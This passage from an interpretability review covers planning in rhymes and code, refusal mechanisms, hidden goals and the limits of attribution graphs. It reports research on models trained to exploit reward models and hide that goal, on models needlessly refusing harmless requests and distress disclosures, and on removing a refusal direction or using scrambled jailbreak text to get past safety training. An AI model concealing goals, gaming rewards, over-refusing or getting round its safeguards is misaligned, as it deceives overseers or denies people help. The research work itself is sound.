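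Another of their examples is less convincing. The program has to compute tetrahedral numbers with the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, and the team traces the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. Judging by the team's prompt template, the task description starts with "Write a function to find". At the word "find", the model hasn't yet read what it has to compute, so the feature can't be a plan for this formula, even though suppressing it changes the program. Features can therefore pass the two-part test without being plans. The researchers also report that some features passed although most of the tokens they promote were unrelated to the task.

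### Changing the rhyme of a couplet

For the couplets, Maar and colleagues collected first lines from ten rhyme families. They computed a steering vector for each change of rhyme from 85 lines per family:

$$\mathbf{s} = 1.5\,\left(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}}$ are the average residual stream vectors at one layer and one token position, for lines in the old and new rhyme families. The team added $\mathbf{s}$ at that position in first lines held back for testing, then let the model write the second line. For each model and pair of families, the team used the layer and position where steering worked best.

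When steered towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about as often as they normally produced the correct one, with few exceptions. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Hanna and Ameisen did a similar experiment with transcoder features. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14B model normally rhymes about 60% of the time. The success rate may be lower because the researchers chose features with a simple rule that misses many relevant ones, whereas a steering vector includes everything that differs on average between the two groups of lines.

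However, a changed rhyme is weak evidence of planning. In most models, steering worked when applied at the last word of the first line, so the vector may make the model treat "brick" as if it rhymed with "rain". A model that writes the second line without planning and uses the first line's last word to choose a rhyme only at the end would respond the same way.

The graphs for the larger Qwen3 models show this kind of looking back. Near the end of the second line, features that represent the approaching line ending cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, and the rhyme information moves forward. When Hanna and Ameisen activated these features early, models above 0.6B rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When they suppressed the features, the rhyming rate fell below 20% on couplets that the models normally complete with a rhyme.

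### Whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme

Backward planning, in which a model chooses the earlier words of a line to lead up to a rhyme, would distinguish planning from looking back at the first line when the rhyme is due. Maar and colleagues tested for it by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the model's second line, then having the model supply that word again. If the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every" in preparation for a rhyme with "brick", it should choose "trick" or another such word unusually often. Every model chose words from the correct rhyme family more often than chance. The rates were similar for lines the models had written under steering.

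Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about planning. They gave each model two versions of the second line without its last word, one written normally and one written while the model was steered towards a new rhyme. They then steered the model towards that rhyme as it completed each version. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier steering didn't seem to have made the model choose words that led up to it.

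Both studies include Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the unfinished line is the only clue to the rhyme in Maar's test, while in the other test steering already pushes the model strongly towards the new rhyme, so the wording can add less.

Another result supports this explanation. When Hanna and Ameisen switched steering off for the last word, the models returned to the original rhyme almost every time after the normal wording, but only about 60% of the time after the steered wording. The comparison exaggerates the difference because they had selected couplets that the models rhymed correctly. Still, the steered wording may have made the original rhyme less suitable.

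Together, the two studies suggest that open models do some preparation for a rhyme, but mostly just before they reach it. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme information forward. These heads usually affect the model's choice of words only towards the end of the line. In one example, steering changed "every trick" to "sun and rain", where "sun and" leads up to "rain", but the earlier part of the line stayed the same.

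Hanna and Ameisen also found a few couplets in which a "say night" feature is active before Qwen3 14B writes "in the night". When they activated features of this type in unrelated children's stories, only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs were coherent, contained the feature's word and led up to it. The 70% success rate for Haiku isn't comparable, because it counts only the last word of the line.

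Gemma 2 2B completes Anthropic's couplet about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues checked each step and found no feature that met their conditions for planning. Features that promote "habit" affected only the last word, where they combined with features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". They conclude that the model improvises. But this result comes from a single couplet, where slight preparation of the kind Maar's team measured over thousands of lines could easily go unnoticed.

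### Where models keep the rhyme

In Haiku, injecting a planned word had an effect only at the newline between the two lines. Ma and Rui looked for this in larger open models using activation patching, which means copying activity from one run of a model into another. They ran each model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", for example. They then copied the activity at one token position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The results below are for copying all layers at once, with five pairs of lines and 20 samples per pair:

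| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B makes much use of the newline. Copying the last word's activity works in its early layers but loses its effect around layer 30, where copying the newline's activity works instead. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. Copying only what they carry produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% for copying the full activity at the best single layer. These figures are rough because there were only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs.

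Probes could also read the rhyme from the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but copying it had almost no effect in those models. As in the animal stories, the information was present but the models apparently didn't rely on it.

Maar and colleagues independently found that Gemma 3 27B responds strongly to steering at the newline. The only other model that did was Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. A sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B has a feature for words that rhyme with "night". This feature is also active at the newline after the first line, but not at the newline after the second, where the rhyme is already complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't show this pattern.

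The type of transcoder might also matter, since the Haiku graphs used cross-layer transcoders and the Qwen3 graphs used per-layer ones. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested open cross-layer transcoders on models including Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers registered in advance that they would count a model as improvising if they found no features for the coming rhyme at the newline and no intervention there changed the last word of the line. Every combination they tested met both criteria. Cross-layer transcoders are therefore not enough to reveal a plan like Haiku's in these models, though the open ones are much smaller than Haiku's and may lack the necessary features.

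In the same experiments, suppressing the features at another position, the final token, did change the output, although the features weren't normally active there. Suppressing an inactive feature means adding the reverse of its vector, so a change in the output doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature.

Even in Gemma 3 27B, the newline may encode only the required sound, not a planned word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards one of two words that rhyme with each other, "night" and "light". In a test with a single first line, steering at the newline changed a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. In Haiku, by contrast, injecting "green" overrode the rhyme. Gemma 3 27B is the closest open counterpart to Haiku so far, but there is little evidence that it plans particular words. None of these studies made an attribution graph of a couplet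 in this model, although Google DeepMind has released transcoders for it.

### Why a missing feature proves little

If a transcoder has no feature for a planned word, the plan ends up in the error nodes, and the model appears to be improvising. The plan may also be spread over several features that nobody recognises as belonging together. Automatic rules for finding planned words can also miss plans. Nainani's test, for instance, requires a feature to promote the word directly, which would exclude a feature that works only by activating later ones.

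Hanna and Ameisen found good evidence of missing features when they studied Chinese measure words. These come between a number and a noun and depend on the noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The graphs contained features for the upcoming noun but often none for the measure word. Swapping the noun features still changed the measure word to the expected one in up to 52% of cases, about twice as often as when the researchers blocked all effects through later layers. The later MLP layers must therefore have contributed to the change, even where the transcoders had no feature for their contribution.

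A simple calculation shows how little one negative result means. Let $p$ be the initial probability that a model plans its couplets, and let $q$ be the chance that the method finds the planned word in a given couplet if the model does plan. After $n$ couplets in which the method finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$P = \frac{p\,(1-q)^n}{p\,(1-q)^n + (1-p)}$$

The Haiku team found planned words in about half of its poems, so $q = 0.5$ is a reasonable guess. One negative couplet then lowers the probability that the model plans only from $p = 0.5$ to 0.33, while five lower it to 0.03. The figure for five assumes that each couplet is an independent test. If the transcoder has no features for planned words at all, $q$ is zero, and no number of negative couplets would change the probability.

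Activation patching avoids this problem because it copies all the activity at a position, whether or not a transcoder can describe it. Ma and Rui's negative results are therefore stronger evidence than a missing feature. But they aren't conclusive, because a model could keep the rhyme in two places and follow the last word when the two conflict. Maar and colleagues found such a backup in Gemma 3 27B, which still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the last word or the newline, but not when they blocked both. Blocking attention to the last word in Llama 3.1 70B would show whether it, too, can fall back on the newline.

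### Size, model family and training

Within Qwen3, planning for the next word or two clearly improves with size. The evidence on couplets is more mixed. In Maar's study, larger models generally rhymed better and showed more signs of preparing for the rhyme. But size alone can't explain which models use the newline, since Gemma 2 9B does and Llama 3.1 70B apparently doesn't. Within Gemma 3, the effect is absent at 12B and strong at 27B.

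Gemma treats the comma and newline at the end of a line as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma 3 models split them too. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is Gemma's architecture or its training.

Fine-tuning doesn't seem necessary for planning. Steering at the newline works in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In the grammar tasks, the pretrained Qwen3 models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the fine-tuned ones were much better at choosing between "is" and "are", which required arithmetic.

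Fine-tuning may still improve models' plans. The pretrained Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 programming tasks that the fine-tuned version solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 that the fine-tuned version solved by planning. This comparison favours the fine-tuned model, because Nainani and colleagues selected tasks that it could solve. But they also found that the pretrained model often planned badly. In the tetrahedral number task, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus sign feature led it to the right formula.

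Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why pretraining might teach models little about planning. During pretraining, a model always continues from the correct text, even if its last prediction was wrong. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still continues from "an", so its mistake has no effect on the words that follow. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own words and receives a score for the result, might reward planning more. The studies that compare pretrained with fine-tuned models don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other fine-tuning.

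## Refusal and recognition of unknown names in open models

The graphs of Haiku suggest that it declines to answer by default unless it recognises the subject, and that features for many particular harms feed into general "harmful request" features. Researchers found related mechanisms in open models, some before the Haiku papers appeared and most by simpler methods than attribution graphs.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma

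In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

The researchers used ready-made sparse autoencoders to see which features were active on the last token of each name. For each feature $j$ and type of name $t$, they computed a separation score:

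$$s_{j,t} = f_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}} - f_{j,t}^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature active on 80% of unknown films and 10% of known ones scores 0.7 for films. The team picked the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types, so it had to work for all of them. Reversing the subtraction gave a feature for known names.

In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature responds to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film title "20 Angry Men". The known-name feature responds to LeBron James and "12 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

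"Do I Know This Entity?" tested the known-name and unknown-name features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature's vector to the residual stream made the model decline almost every question. Adding the known-name vector made it decline slightly less often than it did with no vector added, and in one example it invented an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so these interventions, like those on Haiku, pushed the model's activations well outside their normal range.

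The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, an earlier Google DeepMind release, and were trained on the base model's activations on pretraining text. Their features still control whether the chat model responds that it doesn't know. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning reused a mechanism the base model already had. This supports the idea more directly than the Haiku study did.

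### What the Haiku graphs added, and what they missed

The Gemma experiments show that the features can control whether the model answers, but they don't show how the features connect to the rest of the model. The Haiku graphs show some of those connections. In these graphs, the dialogue format alone activates "can't answer" features, and "known answer" features suppress them.

It is unclear whether Gemma also declines by default. Without intervention, the chat model declined only some of the questions about unknown names. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes". Neither result is what one would expect from a model that declines unless it recognises the name. Gemma may instead answer by default and decline only when it detects an unfamiliar name, but testing this would require tracing what activates its refusal.

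The two models also respond differently to similar interventions:

| Features strengthened | Gemma 2 2B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | Declines almost all questions about unknown names, and one about a famous player | Still answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan |
| Known name or answer | Declines slightly less often | Invents a sport for Michael Batkin |

The features may not be equivalent. Ferrando's team selected its features by testing them on many names, while the Haiku team found its own in graphs of individual prompts.

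Attention could also explain the difference. In Gemma, certain attention heads carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was famous, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it. The graphs and standard interventions for Haiku keep attention fixed, so they would not have shown much of this effect if Haiku's "unknown name" features work partly by cutting off access to stored facts.

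A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer, as Haiku's false citation for Andrej Karpathy shows. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that predict whether an answer will be wrong. They took questions that Gemma 2B IT, an earlier chat model, had attempted to answer, and examined its activity just before the answer began. The activity of one feature distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 73.2%. In ordinary text, this feature responds to undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". The team didn't test whether changing it would prevent mistakes. The published account of the Karpathy example doesn't describe a comparable feature.

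### One direction for refusal, or several

Most work on harmful requests in open models uses directions in the residual stream instead of features. A direction is a vector, and researchers measure how far the model's activations extend along it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, found one direction for refusal in each of the open chat models it examined. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

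Later studies found a more complicated structure. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) showed that many different directions can control refusal and that together they form cones. A cone contains every vector of the form

$$\lambda_1\mathbf{v}_1 + \lambda_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \cdots + \lambda_k\mathbf{v}_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

With $k = 1$, the cone is a single direction, so the earlier finding is a special case. The two results are compatible, because showing that one direction controls refusal doesn't rule out others. The cone result also fits the loose groups of refusal features in Haiku.

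*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. But steering with any of these directions had similar effects. The model refused more harmful requests and also needlessly refused more harmless ones. Results from sparse autoencoders suggest that this is because the categories share a core of refusal features, though each also has its own features that shape how the model words its refusal.

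Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied written reasoning. They found one direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. A model could represent a request as harmful without refusing it. The Haiku graphs contain the same division, with "harmful request" features leading to separate refusal features.

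The refusal direction can also be active when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. They derived a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. In Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, this direction contributed to refusals to engage with the disclosures. The models apparently treated some disclosures as dangerous requests.

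Suppressing refusal often made the responses riskier, for example when the model answered but overlooked the person's distress. A protocol written with clinicians worked much better. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many that Phi-4-mini had refused, it reduced refusals from 35% to 2% and responses with at least one flagged risk from 45% to 3%, as judged by another language model.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether the protocol worked by shifting the model's activity along the refusal direction. When they reversed this shift, many refusals came back in Phi-4-mini but none did in Llama 3.1 8B, so in Llama the protocol must act largely through something else. A direction can control refusal in an experiment without explaining why the model refuses or engages in a given case, which is what attribution graphs are meant to show.

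### The decision to refuse and its wording

Anthropic traced Haiku's refusals back from their first word. That word depends on how the model phrases a refusal as well as on whether it refuses.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) shows how easily the decision to refuse can be confused with the wording of the refusal. It identified 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B by their effect on the balance between refusing and agreeing. Disabling them changed the format of the response on 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but the model almost never complied. The neurons control which standard refusal Qwen uses. A graph traced from the first word of a Qwen refusal might consist largely of such neurons. The Haiku interventions avoid this problem to some extent, since they changed whether Haiku wrote the advertisement and not just how it apologised.

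Refusal features may also be active at similar places in different models. In Haiku, "harmful request" features are often active on the newlines between the user's message and the start of the assistant's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) followed seven refusal-linked transcoder features in a chat version of Gemma 2 while the model continued a harmful text. The features were almost inactive until the researchers inserted the marker that opens the model's turn. They then became strongly active at the marker, and the model switched to refusing. This resembles the Haiku case in which the model began to comply and refused only at the start of a new sentence. In both models, knowledge that a text is harmful seems to affect the response mainly at certain points. But the Gemma result shows only when the features were active in a single example, and the researchers didn't trace what activates them.

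### Few attribution graphs of refusal

The August 2025 joint survey by Lindsey and colleagues doesn't list refusal among the behaviours that the open replications had traced. A few attempts to trace it have appeared since, but none repeats the Haiku study with both a graph of the whole circuit and tests of its main steps.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) built attribution graphs for Llama-2-7B-chat, but memory limits restricted its main analysis to the first 6 of 32 layers. Anthropic found Haiku's refusal features deeper in the model than its "harmful request" features, so a graph of the earliest layers would probably miss the last steps of a similar circuit. *CRaFT* (2026) built feature graphs of refusal with cross-layer transcoders and reported that a feature's connections to the output are a better guide to its role in refusal than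 its activity on harmful prompts.

The closest counterpart to the Haiku study is *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which automates the grouping and labelling of neurons in attribution graphs. The team applied the method to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. Across more than 150 variants of the prompt, the rate of harmful advice ranged from 0% to 88.5%. The team made a graph for each variant and sorted the neurons into 20 groups by what activated them and how they affected the output.

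One group of 13 neurons, labelled "pills safety redirect", contributed more on the variants where the model gave less harmful advice (a correlation of −0.70). Changing the group's activity also changed how often the model gave harmful advice, in the expected direction. Another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", had a similar correlation of −0.57, but when the researchers switched it off, the harmful advice disappeared, the opposite of what its label suggests. Each test used only 50 responses, but this difference is too large to be noise. Like the "unknown name" features in Haiku, the second group shows that a plausible label and a correlation don't establish what a component does without an intervention.

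Goel and colleagues also made attribution graphs, but they studied 20 responses that paid too little attention to the person's distress, not refusals. They traced up to ten distinctive words in each response. One of the three small models that wrote the responses, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had no released transcoders, so the team used Qwen3-1.7B to analyse its text. Those graphs therefore show how Qwen3-1.7B processes text that another model wrote. The researchers call all their graphs descriptive and ran no interventions on them.

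### Why chat models are harder to trace

Goel and colleagues say they used smaller models because the chat models in their main study lacked open weights or compatible transcoders. This was a serious obstacle when the open tools first appeared. The original transcoders for Gemma 2 2B came from Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope's autoencoders were trained on the base model, and its transcoders probably were too. Researchers can still apply these transcoders to the chat version, as *CodeCircuit* (2026) did for a programming task.

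The mismatch matters more for refusal, because Anthropic's transcoders that were trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. In a graph made with such a transcoder, much of the refusal circuit might end up in error nodes. The features in *Any-Depth Alignment* suggest that the Gemma transcoders capture some of the refusal circuit, though perhaps not all of it.

The obstacle is smaller now that circuit-tracer supports transcoders for the fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, two of the chat models in Goel's study. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* instead trained its own transcoders for the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B.

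Model size isn't a complete barrier to attribution either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used attribution to study expressions of distress in the fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model impossible puzzles and repeatedly told it that its answers were wrong. The share of responses scoring at least 5 out of 10 for frustration rose from 10% at the start to 62.5% by the last turn. They condensed this behaviour into a short prompt with a steering vector and identified 41 neurons linked to it. A similar study of refusal now looks feasible, so the lack of one is probably due more to what researchers have chosen to trace than to Gemma itself.

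### Hidden goals in open models

Nobody appears to have published an attribution graph of a hidden goal in an open model. The obvious candidate is the Llama 3.3 70B model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to exploit reward models, but studies of that model have used other methods.

The LessWrong post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compared 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, where one response in each pair hid a goal and the other admitted it. It found 43 sparse autoencoder features whose average activity differed significantly between the two kinds of response, after correcting for testing 65,536 features at once. The exact count is doubtful because one of the five features the post lists as significant misses the corrected threshold.

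The larger problem is that the two responses in each pair contain different words. One feature is active on phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for the user's question. These features may therefore detect an evasive style of writing without representing the hidden goal. Some of the difference was already present in the original Llama, which had no such goal, and the effect disappeared when the analysis included the whole conversation. The author ran no interventions and doesn't claim that the features cause concealment.

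*Did you lie?* (2026) asked both the original Llama and the hidden-goal version 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours. Both gave unreliable accounts of themselves, and the study suggests that the hidden-goal version may be unable to report its goal even if it isn't lying. A lie detector trained on such answers could fail for the same reason. The attribution graphs for Haiku avoided this problem because they didn't rely on the model's own account.

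An attribution graph of the 70B model would need a very large set of transcoders, and the library's documentation lists none for it. Using neurons instead may avoid this need, since Arora and colleagues repeated their automated analysis on Qwen3 32B without training a transcoder. Half of the models with planted behaviours in *AuditBench* are also based on Qwen3 32B, so researchers could try to trace one of those first.

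## How far the graphs can be trusted

Anthropic estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts. The estimate is rough because the researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. All the published cases come from that quarter. Lindsey and colleagues call these cases existence proofs, meaning that each is evidence that a mechanism operates in Haiku in at least one context. They also call them a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect.

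This selection does little to weaken the evidence in any one case. The team tried to run its interventions only after choosing a case, so the results could still count against the graph, as they did for the "unknown name" features. But the cases can't show how often Haiku uses a mechanism. If the method works best on computations with a few distinct steps, the published cases will also make Haiku's computation look simpler than it is. Even in these cases, the team says it found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

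### How well the graphs predict interventions

In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each active feature in turn from the original model and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's influence in the graph, which includes its indirect paths to the output, predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity. The longer paths therefore carry useful information about the original model.

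The team then checked how much removing each feature changed the activity of later features. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence values was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which. But the test ignores whether an effect is an increase or a decrease, so it can't detect an edge with the wrong sign.

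A stricter test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change to both models and measured how the activity in later layers shifted. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the shift in the replacement model and $\mathbf{v}$ the shift in the original. One layer later, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The squared error, relative to the size of the shift, was about 0.4. These two figures fit together, because if both shifts have the same length,

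$$\frac{\|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2} = 2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = 2 - 1.6 = 0.4$$

One layer after the change, the two models seem to respond about equally strongly, in directions about 37 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this is good agreement.

The agreement between the local replacement model and the original model gets much worse over several layers. The directions diverge gradually, while the sizes can become completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The team suspects that frozen normalisation is the cause, since the original model rescales a vector that has grown and the local replacement model doesn't. Per-layer transcoders had similar directional agreement, so the problem isn't specific to the cross-layer design.

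Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem to conflict with the successful interventions in the case studies. One reason may be that the case studies test much less. They usually change a whole supernode and check whether other supernodes become more or less active and whether the answer changes. The team writes that a graph would ideally predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer on any other feature. The cosine figures are also for 18L rather than Haiku, whose transcoder had almost twice the reconstruction error.

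### What an intervention can confirm

Some interventions are bound to agree with the graph. Suppose feature B has a preactivation of 5, of which 3 comes from feature A. Reversing A changes its contribution to −3, so B's preactivation should fall to −1 and B should switch off. If B reads from the last layer that constrained patching holds fixed, this result is guaranteed in the original model, and the experiment only repeats the arithmetic used to compute the edge. Some of the 0.72 correlation is probably guaranteed for the same reason, since the team fixed the outputs of three layers in that test.

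In the layers after the fixed ones, the original model computes normally, so the graph's prediction can fail. Lindsey and colleagues give two possible reasons. Mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh the predicted effect, or a chain of steps in the graph may not exist in the original model. Changes in the model's output are therefore stronger evidence for the graph. In the Dallas example, the fall in the "Texas" features when the team suppressed "Dallas" is weak evidence, while the change in output from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much stronger.

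Even when suppressing a feature changes the output, it can remain unclear how the model arrived at the new answer. When Ameisen's team suppressed the feature for an input ending in 6 in the problem 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for an input ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment shows that these features affect the last digit, but the team warns against reading much into such numbers.

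A weak effect is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the model may compensate. Kamath and colleagues had to change what roughly 3% to 10% of all attention heads responded to before they saw a clear effect. When they also froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head takes over.

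### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues give examples of prompts on which their graphs explain little or nothing. In one, Haiku has to say when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it correctly answers "B". The graph accurately traces this answer to features active on the "B" in the question, but it doesn't show how the model knew which option to choose. The model chooses by attending to the right option, and the graph treats attention as given.

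Error nodes can hide just as much. In another example, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, for a macro to search for passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. Attempts to get around a model's safety training often use strange text, so the graphs may work worst on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

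Graphs also normally contain only active features, although the absence of a feature can be decisive. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why its "can't answer" features were inactive. There are tens of millions of inactive features, far too many to check one by one. The team found the relevant ones by comparing the prompts about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin and looking at features active on at least one. This works only if the researcher already has a suitable comparison in mind.

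The features may also be more specific than the concepts a researcher has in mind, as with Haiku's many partial features for "during". A related problem is feature absorption, where a general feature develops gaps because more specific features take over. A feature for American cities, for example, might not respond to New York or Los Angeles. Grouping features into supernodes makes a single graph readable, but another prompt may activate different members of the same group, which makes it hard to check whether a circuit is general.

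### Explaining attention

Kamath and colleagues addressed the gap in attention in July 2025. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions from the residual stream at both. If features describe the residual stream, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\;\mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

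Feature $i$ is active at the attending position, and feature $j$ is active at the position it may attend to. Their activities are $a_i$ and $a_j$, their vectors are $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's fixed matrix. A large positive term means that this pair of features increases the head's attention to feature $j$'s position. The team also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so researchers can see which heads need explaining.

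In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads tend to attend to any option marked by "correct answer" features, and they attend more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The method also supplied the missing step in the French prompt about the opposite of "petit". Features for opposites cause certain heads to attend to the adjective, and these heads help turn "small" into "large". When the team suppressed those features in these heads, Haiku began to predict synonyms of "petit".

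In another example, Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others do so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

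At each layer between two distant features, information can pass through any one of the attention heads or along the residual stream. With eight heads per layer and ten layers in between, there are $9^{10}$ routes, or about 3.5 billion. To avoid tracing so many routes, the team used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the links through MLP layers are then no longer linear and may hold only for a single prompt, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

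A full explanation of where a head attends also has to cover why it didn't attend elsewhere, because positions compete for its attention. The team has no automatic way to find the important reasons. In the question about the war, error nodes hide part of how the "correct answer" features arise.

Researchers working on open models have also tried replacing the attention layers. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It replaces a layer's heads with many more, simpler heads, only a few of which are active on each token. Each simple head writes in one direction, so He and colleagues compare it to a transcoder feature that can read from several positions.

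The graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that explain attention use Lorsa. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University calls the combination of Lorsa and transcoders a complete replacement model. "Complete" means that it covers both attention and MLP layers, not that it makes no errors. Kamath's team had also tried replacing attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. Training Lorsa can leave many of its parameters unused. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) greatly reduced the number of unused parameters by starting training from directions that the original heads use.

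### A toy model with a known circuit

Better coverage of attention doesn't help if the transcoder misrepresents the model's steps. Ameisen and colleagues raised this possibility with their Copenhagen example, where the cross-layer graph omits steps that the per-layer graph contains. Nobody knows the true circuit in that example, so *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a tiny network whose circuit the researchers built by hand.

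The network receives four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It has to detect whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer then computes

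$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore needs two steps, and the second uses only the results of the first.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but with eight active features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each activate for one of the four inputs whose answer is 1. For example, $a-b+c-d$ equals 4 if the inputs are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and at most 2 for any other input, so a feature with a threshold of 3 can activate for this input alone. The feature can then write the correct values of $e$ and $g$ to the first layer and the final answer to the second.

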